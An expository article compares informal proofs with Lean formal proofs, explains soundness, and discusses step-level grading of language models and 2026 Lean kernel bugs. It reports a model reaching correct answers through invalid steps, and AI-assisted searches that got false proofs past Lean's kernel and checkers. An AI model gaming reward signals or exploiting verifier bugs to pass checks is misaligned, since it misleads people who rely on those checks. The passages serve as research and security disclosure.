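# When step-by-step checking certifies a whole proof: formal and informal reasoning compared

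## What does it mean to check a proof one step at a time?

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from premises, which its reader already accepts, and reaches a conclusion through a series of steps. Each step derives a new statement from earlier ones using an inference rule, a general pattern such as "from *P*, and from *if P then Q*, conclude *Q*". A reader normally checks a proof by going through the steps in order and asking whether each one follows.

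Nearly all the proofs mathematicians write are informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with symbols, are meant for a competent reader, and leave out routine steps. A formal proof uses a language with an exact grammar and fixed inference rules, so that a program can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, adds that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but that there are so many that the job calls for a computer. Software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the one most mathematicians choose. Others include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

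AI developers have adopted a similar idea. Language models now write out long chains of reasoning, and one way to train or judge a model is to grade each step instead of only the final answer.

### One theorem, proved twice

Take the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. An informal proof runs:

> Let *a* and *b* be even integers. Then *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s* for some integers *r* and *s*. So *a* + *b* = 2*r* + 2*s* = 2(*r* + *s*). Since *r* + *s* is an integer, *a* + *b* is even.

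The opening sentence defines the letters and states the premises. The context at any point in a proof consists of the assumptions, variables and definitions in force there. In this proof, the context starts with two integers and the assumption that both are even.

The next sentence applies the definition of "even". An even number is twice some integer, so we can write *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*, which adds *r*, *s* and these two equations to the context. The letters have to differ, because writing *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*r* would prove the theorem only for the case where *a* equals *b*.

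The calculation then substitutes the two equations and factors out 2, an unstated use of the distributive law. The last sentence goes from "twice an integer" back to "even". It also uses the fact that the sum of two integers is an integer, which nobody would ask to see proved here.

Readers fill in missing words as well as routine algebra. The classroom proof in ChiliMath's *Sum of Two Even Numbers is Even* starts with "any two integers" and then writes them as 2*x* and 2*y*. Taken literally, this is false, since 3 is not twice an integer. But the theorem is about even numbers, so a reader supplies the missing word "even", probably without noticing.

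The same theorem in Lean looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem two_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  use r + s
  rw [hr, hs]
  ring
```

The line `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, the main human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, and any later proof can cite them. This proof uses its definition of `Even`. A Lean tutorial by the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) notes that Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The prose proof used 2*r* instead, which is equivalent for integers.

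The statement of the theorem comes next. It gives the theorem a name and introduces two integers (`ℤ` is the symbol for the integers). It then lists the premises, with the labels `ha` and `hb`, and puts the conclusion after the colon. The word `by` announces that tactics follow. A tactic is a command that builds part of a proof. Before the first tactic runs, Lean displays this:

```
a b : ℤ
ha : Even a
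hb : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The last line is the goal, the statement still to prove, and everything above it is the context. Other proof assistants make much the same division. According to the *Proof mode* page of Rocq's manual, a goal consists of a conclusion and a local context of hypotheses, variables and definitions.

The first `obtain` uses the premise that *a* is even, which means "there is an integer *r* with *a* = *r* + *r*". The tactic adds such an *r* to the context, along with the equation, which it labels `hr`. The second `obtain` does the same for *b*. Both steps use the rule of existential elimination. Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that to prove a statement *q* from the fact that something has property *p*, it is enough to derive *q* from "*w* has property *p*", where *w* is arbitrary and *q* does not mention *w*. Lean creates a new variable each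 time it applies the rule. Even if the writer reused the letter *r* for the second number, Lean would treat the two as different variables, so the mistake of covering only the case *a* = *b* cannot occur.

The tactic `use r + s` applies existential introduction to the goal. Under this rule, one proves that something with a given property exists by naming a particular thing and proving that it has the property. Here that thing is *r* + *s*, so the goal becomes *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). The tactic `rw`, for "rewrite", replaces *a* with *r* + *r* and *b* with *s* + *s*. This leaves an identity of elementary algebra. The tactic `ring` proves such identities, so no goal remains and the proof is complete.

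Introducing errors into the proof shows how Lean catches them. If the writer deletes the premise `hb`, which is roughly the ChiliMath slip, Lean stops at the second `obtain` because it refers to something that does not exist. If the writer types `use r` in place of `use r + s`, Lean accepts the command because *r* is an integer. But after rewriting, the goal is (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) = *r* + *r*, which is false in general, so `ring` fails two lines after the mistake.

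### What the kernel looks at

The tactics are instructions for building a proof term, a single expression in Lean's underlying logical language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks the term and accepts or rejects it. A writer can also type the term directly, as Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows, and the kernel checks it in the same way.

Lean's textbook contains such a term for the even-numbers theorem, which it states for natural numbers, defining an even number as 2 times a natural number. The outermost layer of the term applies existential elimination to the first premise, and the next layer applies the same rule to the second. The third layer uses existential introduction with the sum of the two named numbers, and the innermost layer is a short calculation.

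For each step, the kernel checks whether the rule, applied to the given premises in the given context, yields the stated conclusion. This check is local, meaning that it uses no other information. It doesn't depend on whether the theorem is plausible or the step is useful.

Because of this division of labour, writers can use elaborate tactics without auditing them. According to Lean's reference manual, the worst result of a bug in a tactic is a confusing error message, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Writers need to trust only the kernel and the few other things its result depends on.

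This kind of checking was rare for a long time because formal proofs took so much labour to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years, by Hales's account. In 2026 AI systems took over much of the work. In autoformalization, AI translates informal mathematics into a formal language. Hales's most striking example is the 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September, which took 11 days to generate. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) distinguishes autoformalization from "semi-autoformalization", in which a person guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the rest. Taylor, who calls himself probably the worst student in his Lean class, formalized two joint papers with a colleague within a month.

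### Valid steps, true conclusions, sound systems

In everyday talk, people call a proof "correct" without distinguishing three separate facts: that a step passes a check, that the conclusion is true, and that the system of rules is trustworthy.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, "Every even number is a multiple of four; six is even; therefore six is a multiple of four" is valid, but it reaches a false conclusion from a false first premise.

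An invalid step can lead to a true conclusion. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The step is still invalid, because striking out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 when the correct value is 1/3. Finding an invalid step therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Philosophers call a single argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Logicians also call a whole system of rules sound if whatever it derives from true premises is true, and this is the sense that matters for proof checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines this kind of soundness in terms of validity, requiring that the system allow a derivation only where the argument is valid. The claim covers every derivation the rules permit, including those nobody has written yet, and establishing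 it requires an argument about the rules themselves.

In the even-numbers example, the kernel checks the steps of the proof. It doesn't test the theorem by adding pairs of even numbers. So anyone who believes the theorem because Lean accepted the proof is relying on the soundness of Lean's rules as well as on the checks.

### Grading the answer or the steps

Training a language model to solve problems requires some signal of how well it did. That signal can come from the final result alone (outcome supervision) or from the quality of each reasoning step (process supervision).

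Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. A model trained only on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12, which is correct. Outcome supervision would reward this solution in full, while process supervision would mark the step about days as wrong.

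Uesato and colleagues chose that solution because it was bad, so their overall error rates are better evidence. The model trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers, compared with 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions.

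These figures are imprecise because they are averages over raters, who disagreed a good deal about which solutions contained a mistake, even though they were checking the steps of grade-school arithmetic. For the model trained on answers, the rate is 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

The best-known collection of human step labels came a year later from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label each step of model-written solutions to harder mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose wrong solutions that looked convincing, because it expected to learn more from them. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75%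 of the time on a screening test.

The team trained a step verifier on these labels, a model that labels each step of an informal argument right or wrong. Given many attempts at each problem, the verifier picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, far more than a comparable model trained on outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that other researchers have since generated step labels automatically and, more recently, with formal verification tools.

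Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step. They reasoned that when there is no answer to compare with, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. A solution with no mistaken steps therefore counts as correct. A mathematician who trusts a theorem because Lean's kernel accepted every step seems to make the same inference, though the kernel applies fixed rules to a formal object and the labellers were reading prose. When does the fact that every step passed a check justify accepting the conclusion?

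## Why do valid steps add up to a valid proof in a formal system?

In a formal system, a soundness theorem justifies inferring that a proof is valid from the validity of its steps. The theorem establishes that the system's rules are sound, and proving it requires checking each rule only once, however long the derivations are.

Without such a theorem, showing that a conclusion follows from its premises would mean examining every situation in which the premises hold, and there are usually infinitely many. Harvey Mudd College's *Natural Deduction in Predicate Logic* gives this as the reason for having a proof system, which replaces the search with a step-by-step argument whose rules preserve truth. Natural deduction, the system it describes, is close to the way mathematicians argue in prose.

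### Derivations as trees

The basic unit is a judgement, written Γ ⊢ φ and read "the context Γ entails the formula φ", where Γ is a list of assumptions. A rule takes some judgements as premises and yields a new one. In the table, "→" means "if ... then", "∀x" means "for all x", and "Γ, φ" is the context Γ with φ added.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | nothing | Γ ⊢ φ, if φ is in Γ |
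| "If" elimination | Γ ⊢ φ → ψ and Γ ⊢ φ | Γ ⊢ ψ |
| "If" introduction | Γ, φ ⊢ ψ | Γ ⊢ φ → ψ |
| "For all" elimination | Γ ⊢ ∀x P(x) | Γ ⊢ P(t), for any term t whose variables do not clash with those in P |
| "For all" introduction | Γ ⊢ P(x) | Γ ⊢ ∀x P(x), if no assumption in Γ mentions x |

The "if" introduction rule removes an assumption from the context and makes it the "if" part of the conclusion. Logicians call this discharging the assumption. An assumption is open until it is discharged.

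A derivation is a tree of judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* traces the format to Gentzen, who put the formula to be proved at the root and the suppositions at the leaves. In the following tree, Γ consists of the assumptions ∀z (P(z) → Q(z)) and ∀z P(z), and the root is at the bottom.

```
Γ ⊢ ∀z (P(z) → Q(z))        Γ ⊢ ∀z P(z)
--------------------        -----------
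  Γ ⊢ P(x) → Q(x)            Γ ⊢ P(x)
  -----------------------------------
               Γ ⊢ Q(x)
             -------------
             Γ ⊢ ∀x Q(x)
```

The leaves come from the assumption rule. Applying "for all" elimination to them, with x as the term, gives the next line down. "If" elimination then gives Q(x), and "for all" introduction gives the root. The last step is allowed because neither assumption mentions x.

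### The soundness induction

A judgement Γ ⊢ φ is valid if every model and assignment that make all of Γ true also make φ true. A model, such as the integers with ordinary addition and multiplication, specifies which objects the variables range over and what each symbol means. An assignment picks an object for each variable not bound by a "for all".

The assumption rule yields only valid judgements, since φ is in Γ. If both premises of "if" elimination are valid, then any model and assignment that make Γ true also make φ → ψ and φ true, so they make ψ true as well.

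"If" introduction has two cases for any model and assignment that make Γ true. If φ is false, φ → ψ is automatically true. If φ is true, then everything in the context "Γ, φ" is true, so the premise guarantees that ψ is true, and φ → ψ is true as well. "For all" elimination is simpler, because if P holds of every object, it holds of whatever object t stands for.

Once every rule has been shown to preserve validity, induction on the number of inferences shows that every derivation ends in a valid line. The Open Logic Project's textbook gives the proof for the sequent calculus, a relative of natural deduction that also writes the assumptions into each line. A derivation with no inferences is a single line of the form "φ entails φ", which is valid. In a longer derivation, the premises of the last inference have shorter derivations, so they are valid by the induction hypothesis. The rule preserves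 validity, so the conclusion is valid too.

The same argument also works backwards. If the root of a tree were invalid, at least one premise of the last step would have to be invalid. At least one premise of the step that produced that premise would then be invalid too, and so on up the tree to an invalid leaf. But all leaves are valid, so the root must be valid.

This argument works for any finite tree, whether it has millions of steps or the six judgements above.

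### The rule for "for all"

"For all" introduction goes from a statement about one thing, x, to a statement about everything. Mathematicians justify this step by saying that x was arbitrary. According to *Natural Deduction for First Order Logic*, a variable is arbitrary when no assumption still in force mentions it.

If Γ ⊢ P(x) is valid and no assumption in Γ contains x, then Γ ⊢ ∀x P(x) is also valid. Suppose a model and an assignment make Γ true, and let *d* be any object in the model. If we change the assignment only so that x stands for *d*, the assumptions in Γ are still true because none of them contains x. Γ ⊢ P(x) is valid under every assignment, so P is true of *d*. Since *d* could have been any object, ∀x P(x) is true.

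The proof uses the side condition at a single point, where the assumptions stay true after x changes. Here is what happens without it:

> Let x = 0. Then x² = 0. So every square is 0.

With the contexts written in, the argument looks like this:

```
x = 0 ⊢ x = 0             assumption
x = 0 ⊢ x² = 0            calculation
x = 0 ⊢ ∀x (x² = 0)       "for all" introduction: not allowed
```

The middle line is valid, but the last one isn't. If x stands for 0 in the integers, the assumption x = 0 is true, but 1² is not 0. A checker searches the assumptions to the left of the ⊢ sign for the letter x, finds it in x = 0, and rejects the step. This check doesn't require the counterexample or the meaning of squaring.

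This check is local only because each line includes its context. A correct use of the rule goes from x − x = 0, for an arbitrary integer x, to x − x = 0 for all x. If a proof recorded only the formulas, this inference would have the same form as the incorrect one, since both would go from "this expression equals 0" to "this expression equals 0 for all x". The difference is in an earlier line, which a reader of an informal proof has to remember.

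*FOL*, a set of lecture slides on first-order logic by Basin, Wolff and Smaus, shows how one invalid step can lead to a false conclusion. The derivation assumes x = 0 and infers ∀x (x = 0), which breaks the side condition. "If" introduction then discharges the assumption and gives x = 0 → ∀x (x = 0). No open assumptions remain, so "for all" introduction may generalise this to every x. Substituting 0 for x gives 0 = 0 → ∀x (x = 0). Since 0 = 0, it follows that every number is 0. The context is now empty and every step after the first inference is correct, so someone who examined only those later steps would find nothing wrong.

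A correct version of the argument about squares discharges the assumption before generalising. From x = 0 ⊢ x² = 0 we get ⊢ x = 0 → x² = 0, and then ⊢ ∀x (x = 0 → x² = 0), which means only that any number equal to 0 has square 0.

Some textbooks use a constant *c* in place of the variable, which requires a further condition. The Open Logic Project requires that *c* occur neither in Γ nor in the general formula φ(x). Without the condition on φ(x), one could start from the truth *c* = *c*, replace only the first *c*, and conclude that everything equals *c*.

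### What the induction depends on

The induction relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook. To see what each contributes, we can drop them one at a time.

Each symbol must keep one meaning throughout a proof, because the soundness proof evaluates every line in the same model. Suppose "natural number" includes 0 in one line and excludes it in another. "Every natural number has a rational reciprocal" is true when 0 is excluded, and "0 is a natural number" is true when it is included. "For all" elimination then gives the false conclusion that 0 has a rational reciprocal.

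The rules have to preserve truth. A system could have an extra rule that infers φ from φ → ψ and ψ. The statements "if 6 is a multiple of 4, then 6 is even" and "6 is even" are both true, but the rule infers from them that 6 is a multiple of 4, which is false. A checker with this rule on its list would still accept the inference, because the step fits the rule's pattern.

A proof must also keep track of every assumption its results depend on. For example, when *a* is not 0, we can infer *b* = *c* from *ab* = *ac*. If someone proves this but records it as "if *ab* = *ac* then *b* = *c*", a later step can set *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. Both products are then 0, so the recorded statement implies that 1 = 2.

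The induction also fails when lemmas depend on each other in a circle. Let Lemma A be "1 = 2" and Lemma B be "2 = 3". Lemma A follows from Lemma B by subtracting 1 from both sides, and Lemma B follows from Lemma A by adding 1. Both inferences preserve truth, and neither hides an assumption. But tracing the dependencies leads from A to B and back to A without reaching a leaf, so the inferences don't form a finite tree and the induction has no base case.

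The checks also have to cover every step, because the induction requires every step to be valid. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by *n* gives 0 = *n*, for any number *n*. So if 999 steps of a proof are valid and the one unchecked step is "0 = 1", the proof can end in any equation between numbers.

Prose can violate any of these conditions without a reader noticing. A proof assistant has to enforce them mechanically.

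### Propositions as types

Lean turns proof checking into type checking, a task familiar from programming languages. In many such languages, every expression has a type. The expression 3 has type ℕ, the type of natural numbers, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has type ℕ → ℕ. The judgement Γ ⊢ *e* : α means that in context Γ, the expression *e* has type α. If *f* has type α → β and *a* has type α, then applying *f* to *a* gives an expression *f a* of type β. If we keep only the types, this is the rule of "if" elimination, which derives β from α → β and α.

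The match extends to the rest of the logic and is called the Curry–Howard correspondence. In *Lean4Lean*, a talk on the theory behind Lean, Carneiro (2024) summarises it by saying that propositions act like types and their terms are the proofs. A proof of φ → ψ is a function that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. A proof of ∀x P(x) is a function that takes any object x and returns a proof of P(x).

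In Lean, the derivation drawn as a tree above becomes a one-line term:

```lean
example (α : Type) (P Q : α → Prop)
    (h₁ : ∀ z, P z → Q z) (h₂ : ∀ z, P z) : ∀ x, Q x :=
  fun x => h₁ x (h₂ x)
```

`h₁` and `h₂` stand for proofs of the two assumptions. The kernel infers that `h₁ x` has type `P x → Q x` and `h₂ x` has type `P x`, so applying the first to the second gives `h₁ x (h₂ x)`, of type `Q x`. Putting `fun x =>` in front makes a function of type `∀ x, Q x`. This is the type the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the proof. Each of the six judgements in the tree corresponds to a part of the term, with `h₁` and `h₂` at the leaves and the whole function at the root.

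In Lean, the order of the context enforces the side condition on "for all", so no separate test is needed. Carneiro sets out the typing rules in *Lean4Lean*, a later paper with the same main title as the talk. Under these rules, a context is a sequence of variables with their types, and each type can refer only to earlier variables. An assumption is a variable whose type is a proposition. The example about squares has the context x : ℤ, h : x = 0. The rule for forming a function removes the last entry, here h. The writer therefore has to discharge the assumption x = 0 before generalising over x, which gives the harmless version of the theorem.

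Two types can also look different but be equal by calculation, such as a statement about 2 + 2 and the same statement about 4. Type theorists call this relation definitional equality. In his talk, Carneiro explains that no program can decide in every case whether it holds. Lean uses an approximation that accepts nothing the rules forbid but sometimes fails to recognise a correct term. These failures do not threaten soundness. Carneiro says they are extremely rare, and a writer can work around them.

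### Keeping definitions in order

Besides the local context, the kernel uses a global environment that holds the definitions and theorems it has accepted. In Carneiro's formal account, an environment starts empty and grows by adding well-typed declarations. A new theorem can cite only names already in the environment. If someone submitted the circular lemmas about 1 = 2 and 2 = 3, whichever came first would cite a name that didn't exist yet, and the kernel would reject it. The kernel also rejects a second declaration of an existing name, so a name's meaning can't change. Lean allows "unsafe" declarations that refer to themselves without a check, but these are not used in checking theorems.

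A proof by induction can look circular because it uses the claim for *n* to prove it for *n* + 1. Lean handles this with a recursor, a function that comes with the declaration of a type, so the proof never has to assume the theorem it is proving. The recursor for natural numbers takes a proof for 0 and a method for proving each case from the previous one, and it returns a proof for all natural numbers.

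Declaring new types can also introduce a contradiction, so Lean restricts the form of these declarations. One of Carneiro's examples is a type T with an element for every function from T to a two-element type. Cantor's theorem shows that, for any collection, there are more functions of this kind than elements, so no such T can exist. The kernel rejects the declaration from its form alone, because it rejects any type whose elements are built from functions that take elements of that same type as inputs.

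Types themselves have types, called universes. Carneiro notes that placing the universe of all types inside itself, though plausible as a rule, leads to Girard's paradox, which makes every proposition provable. This resembles Russell's paradox of 1901, about the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Hales recounts that Russell introduced type theory to make such constructions a syntax error. Lean avoids Girard's paradox with an infinite hierarchy of universes, in which the propositions form the lowest universe and each universe belongs to the next one up.

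A kernel for the paradoxical theory could check every step correctly and still accept a proof of 0 = 1, so someone has to show that Lean's rules are sound.

### Carneiro's model and what it assumes

Lean's rules include much more mathematics than those of first-order logic, such as infinite types and the axiom of choice. Carneiro's master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), gives a model for these rules by interpreting Lean in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus some extra assumptions.

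In the model, each type becomes a set, and each term becomes an element of the set for its type. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with exactly one element, which represents all its proofs. The soundness theorem says that if Lean's rules give *e* the type α, then the set for *e* belongs to the set for α, whatever values the variables in the context take. So if α is a proposition and *e* is a proof of it, the set for α has an element, and α is true. `False` becomes the empty set, so it has no proof. Lean is therefore consistent, meaning that its rules derive no contradiction.

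The set for each universe must be large enough to contain everything that Lean's operations can build from its elements, such as the set of all functions between any two of them. To get such sets, Carneiro assumes that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by taking power sets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The model uses one for each universe above the propositions. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it requires only finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

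The extra assumptions are needed because Lean can in turn build a model of ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals, for every *n*. The two systems are equiconsistent, meaning that a contradiction in one would give a contradiction in the other. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner for the translations between set theory and type theory, and he sees these translations as some reassurance for mathematicians used to sets.

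Any proof that Lean is sound must rest on something that Lean cannot prove, unless Lean is inconsistent. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Lean meets both conditions, and a proof of its soundness would also establish its consistency. A sceptic can ask for a proof of the extra assumption, but that proof will require a further assumption. Even a proof by Lean of its own consistency would give no reason to trust Lean, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

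Gödel's theorem also explains why Carneiro had to assume inaccessible cardinals instead of proving that they exist. An inaccessible cardinal yields a model of ZFC, so if ZFC could prove that one exists, it would prove its own consistency.

Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that what a system proves is true. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is the enlarged system, but it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. They then imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals and receives a Lean proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by 2. They ask whether this person should believe the theorem, or only that Lean is free of contradiction.

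Bresolin and Mamino answer that the theorem must be true. They prove that a statement of second-order arithmetic has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in the set theory. Second-order arithmetic deals with natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. It can express facts about real numbers and most sets of reals in everyday use, but not claims about all functions from the reals to the reals. Bresolin and Mamino describe their set theory as having infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Their proof uses only finitely many at a time, which fits Carneiro's slightly weaker version, with a separate axiom for each number *n* of inaccessible cardinals.

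Carneiro's thesis gave an informal proof about Lean 3, and it has needed repairs. Lean 4 added kernel features that the proof doesn't directly cover. When he began to formalize the thesis, he also found an error in the proof of unique typing, the claim that all the types of a given term are definitionally equal. The proof sorted derivations into levels, and substituting a term of level *j* into one of level *i* was supposed to give a result of level max(*i*, *j*), but he could get only *i* + *j*. He still believes the claim but now calls it a conjecture. Soundness is unaffected, because other ways of constructing the model avoid unique typing.

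The result now has a machine-checked version. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced a kernel, con-leche, and a proof that every environment it accepts has a set-theoretic model following Carneiro's. Con-leche has accepted all of Mathlib, so Mathlib has such a model if, as the proof assumes, the set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which covers con-leche's code but not the compiler and runtime used to run it.

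## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

It can. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found several ways to make Lean's official kernel accept a proof of a false statement. None of these exploits showed that Lean's rules are unsound. The kernel is a program that applies those rules, and it can have bugs that a soundness theorem about the rules doesn't cover.

If a programmer left out the side condition on "for all" introduction, the kernel would accept the argument that every square is 0. The rule as stated in logic would still be sound, but the user would see the same result as for a correct proof. Every other statement would become provable too, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In Lean, the standard contradiction is the proposition `False`, and a soundness bug is one that lets the kernel accept a proof of it.

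The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. Besides the axioms and the kernel, it includes the hardware, the compiler that turns the kernel into machine code, and the runtime, which manages memory while the kernel runs. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults outside the axioms and kernel. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, reports that older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large integers, can give wrong results in rare cases, and that some Linux releases of Lean had used an old version. The other fault was in a 32-bit counter the runtime uses to manage memory. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and use the resulting corruption to produce a proof of `False`.

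### Two designs for a small kernel

The usual way to limit the risk is to keep the kernel small. The idea goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the proof-checking project Automath in 1967. A short, simple program should be able to check a proof, however complicated the software that found it.

Lean and Rocq store each proof as a complete object, the proof term, so anyone can write another program to recheck it. The main independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Another is Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean itself.

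The LCF design, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, needs no stored proof. An LCF system has a data type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. One of these functions might carry out "if" elimination by taking the theorems Γ ⊢ φ → ψ and Γ ⊢ φ and returning Γ ⊢ ψ. A tactic can call the kernel's functions in any order, but it has no other way to produce a theorem. Milner designed the programming language ML to enforce this restriction. Once a theorem exists, the system can discard the steps that led to it. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light all follow this design.

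Discarding the steps saves a lot of memory but leaves nothing for a second program to check. Users of an LCF system therefore rely on a single kernel and on the compiler that keeps other code from creating theorems.

The size of the kernel also depends on the logic. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, compares the options in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. Isabelle's developers construct recursive data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, which he describes as tedious work. The code for these constructions is outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel has the rules for such types built in, which saves work but puts the most intricate bookkeeping in the trusted part of the program.

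### The Collatz case

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. The procedure halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Collatz conjectured that it always reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

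De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types, whose elements can contain collections of elements of the same type, such as a tree in which each node carries a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates the declaration of such a type into a simpler one and checks the result. The translation dropped any parameter not used to build the type's elements, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. De Moura classes this as an implementation bug because Lean's type theory does not allow the unchecked expression.

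In ordinary use, an outer layer of Lean catches such expressions before they reach the kernel. Getting around that layer takes a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can pass declarations directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprograms because Lean's design treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted, so soundness can't depend on another part of the program blocking bad terms. An attacker could also bypass such a block by editing Lean's compiled files or its memory.

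Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated bug. It was missing a check in expressions that extract one component from a structure, and the false proof used such an expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

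According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the false proof could also pass comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted writers. Comparator starts from a separate file containing the statement to be proved, confirms that the submission proves this statement from permitted axioms, then runs a kernel on an exported copy of the proof. Lean's developers urged users in the release notes to update nanoda as well as Lean.

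Someone looking for a bad proof that two kernels will both accept can combine a bug in one with a different bug in the other, as was done in the Collatz proof. The chance of both kernels accepting the same bad proof would be tiny if they failed at random and independently, but a deliberate search doesn't meet those conditions.

### Does a second checker help?

Paulson published his post on 30 July, while the Collatz case was still news. He wrote that he knew of no instance of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car towed behind the main one. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent checker had failed.

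Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes. Lean's developers fixed them in six changes. Nanoda caught all of these mistakes.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem, and lists no known soundness effect for the other two. Only one could have got a false proof past comparator running without a second kernel. Even so, nanoda had now caught errors of the kind Paulson had in mind. But they came from a deliberate search, whereas he was asking whether a second checker had ever made a difference in practice.

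The search continued through August, and on 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, about this bug hunt. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more routes to a proof of `False`, all of which Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models. One was the overflowing counter, which did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime.

Another flaw involved Lean's test for definitional equality, which misses some true equalities. The kernel cached earlier results and chained them, so the result of a test could depend on what the kernel had already checked. An OpenAI agent used this flaw to build two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejects.

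Nanoda did accept a false proof based on the remaining bug. When the kernel could not work out whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as not being one instead of rejecting it, which let a forbidden step through. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug. In the Collatz case, by contrast, nanoda did not share the official kernel's error, but lean4lean did because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's design.

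A second checker helps most when its author has not followed the first one closely, but even then it offers no guarantee. Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is better supported than his complaint about stored proofs. Four of the twelve kernel changes listed for Lean 4.33.0 concern inductive types, which Isabelle handles outside its kernel. Paulson points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, though few, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

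The search results also depended on how good the AI models were. In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs and found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found one in Lean in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumar's and Selsam's results followed within weeks. The clean result in March was therefore weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no bugs.

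### Kernels that come with a proof

Testing can find bugs in a kernel, but showing that none remain requires proving that the kernel never accepts a bad proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he came to build such a kernel while on leave from the organisation that develops Lean.

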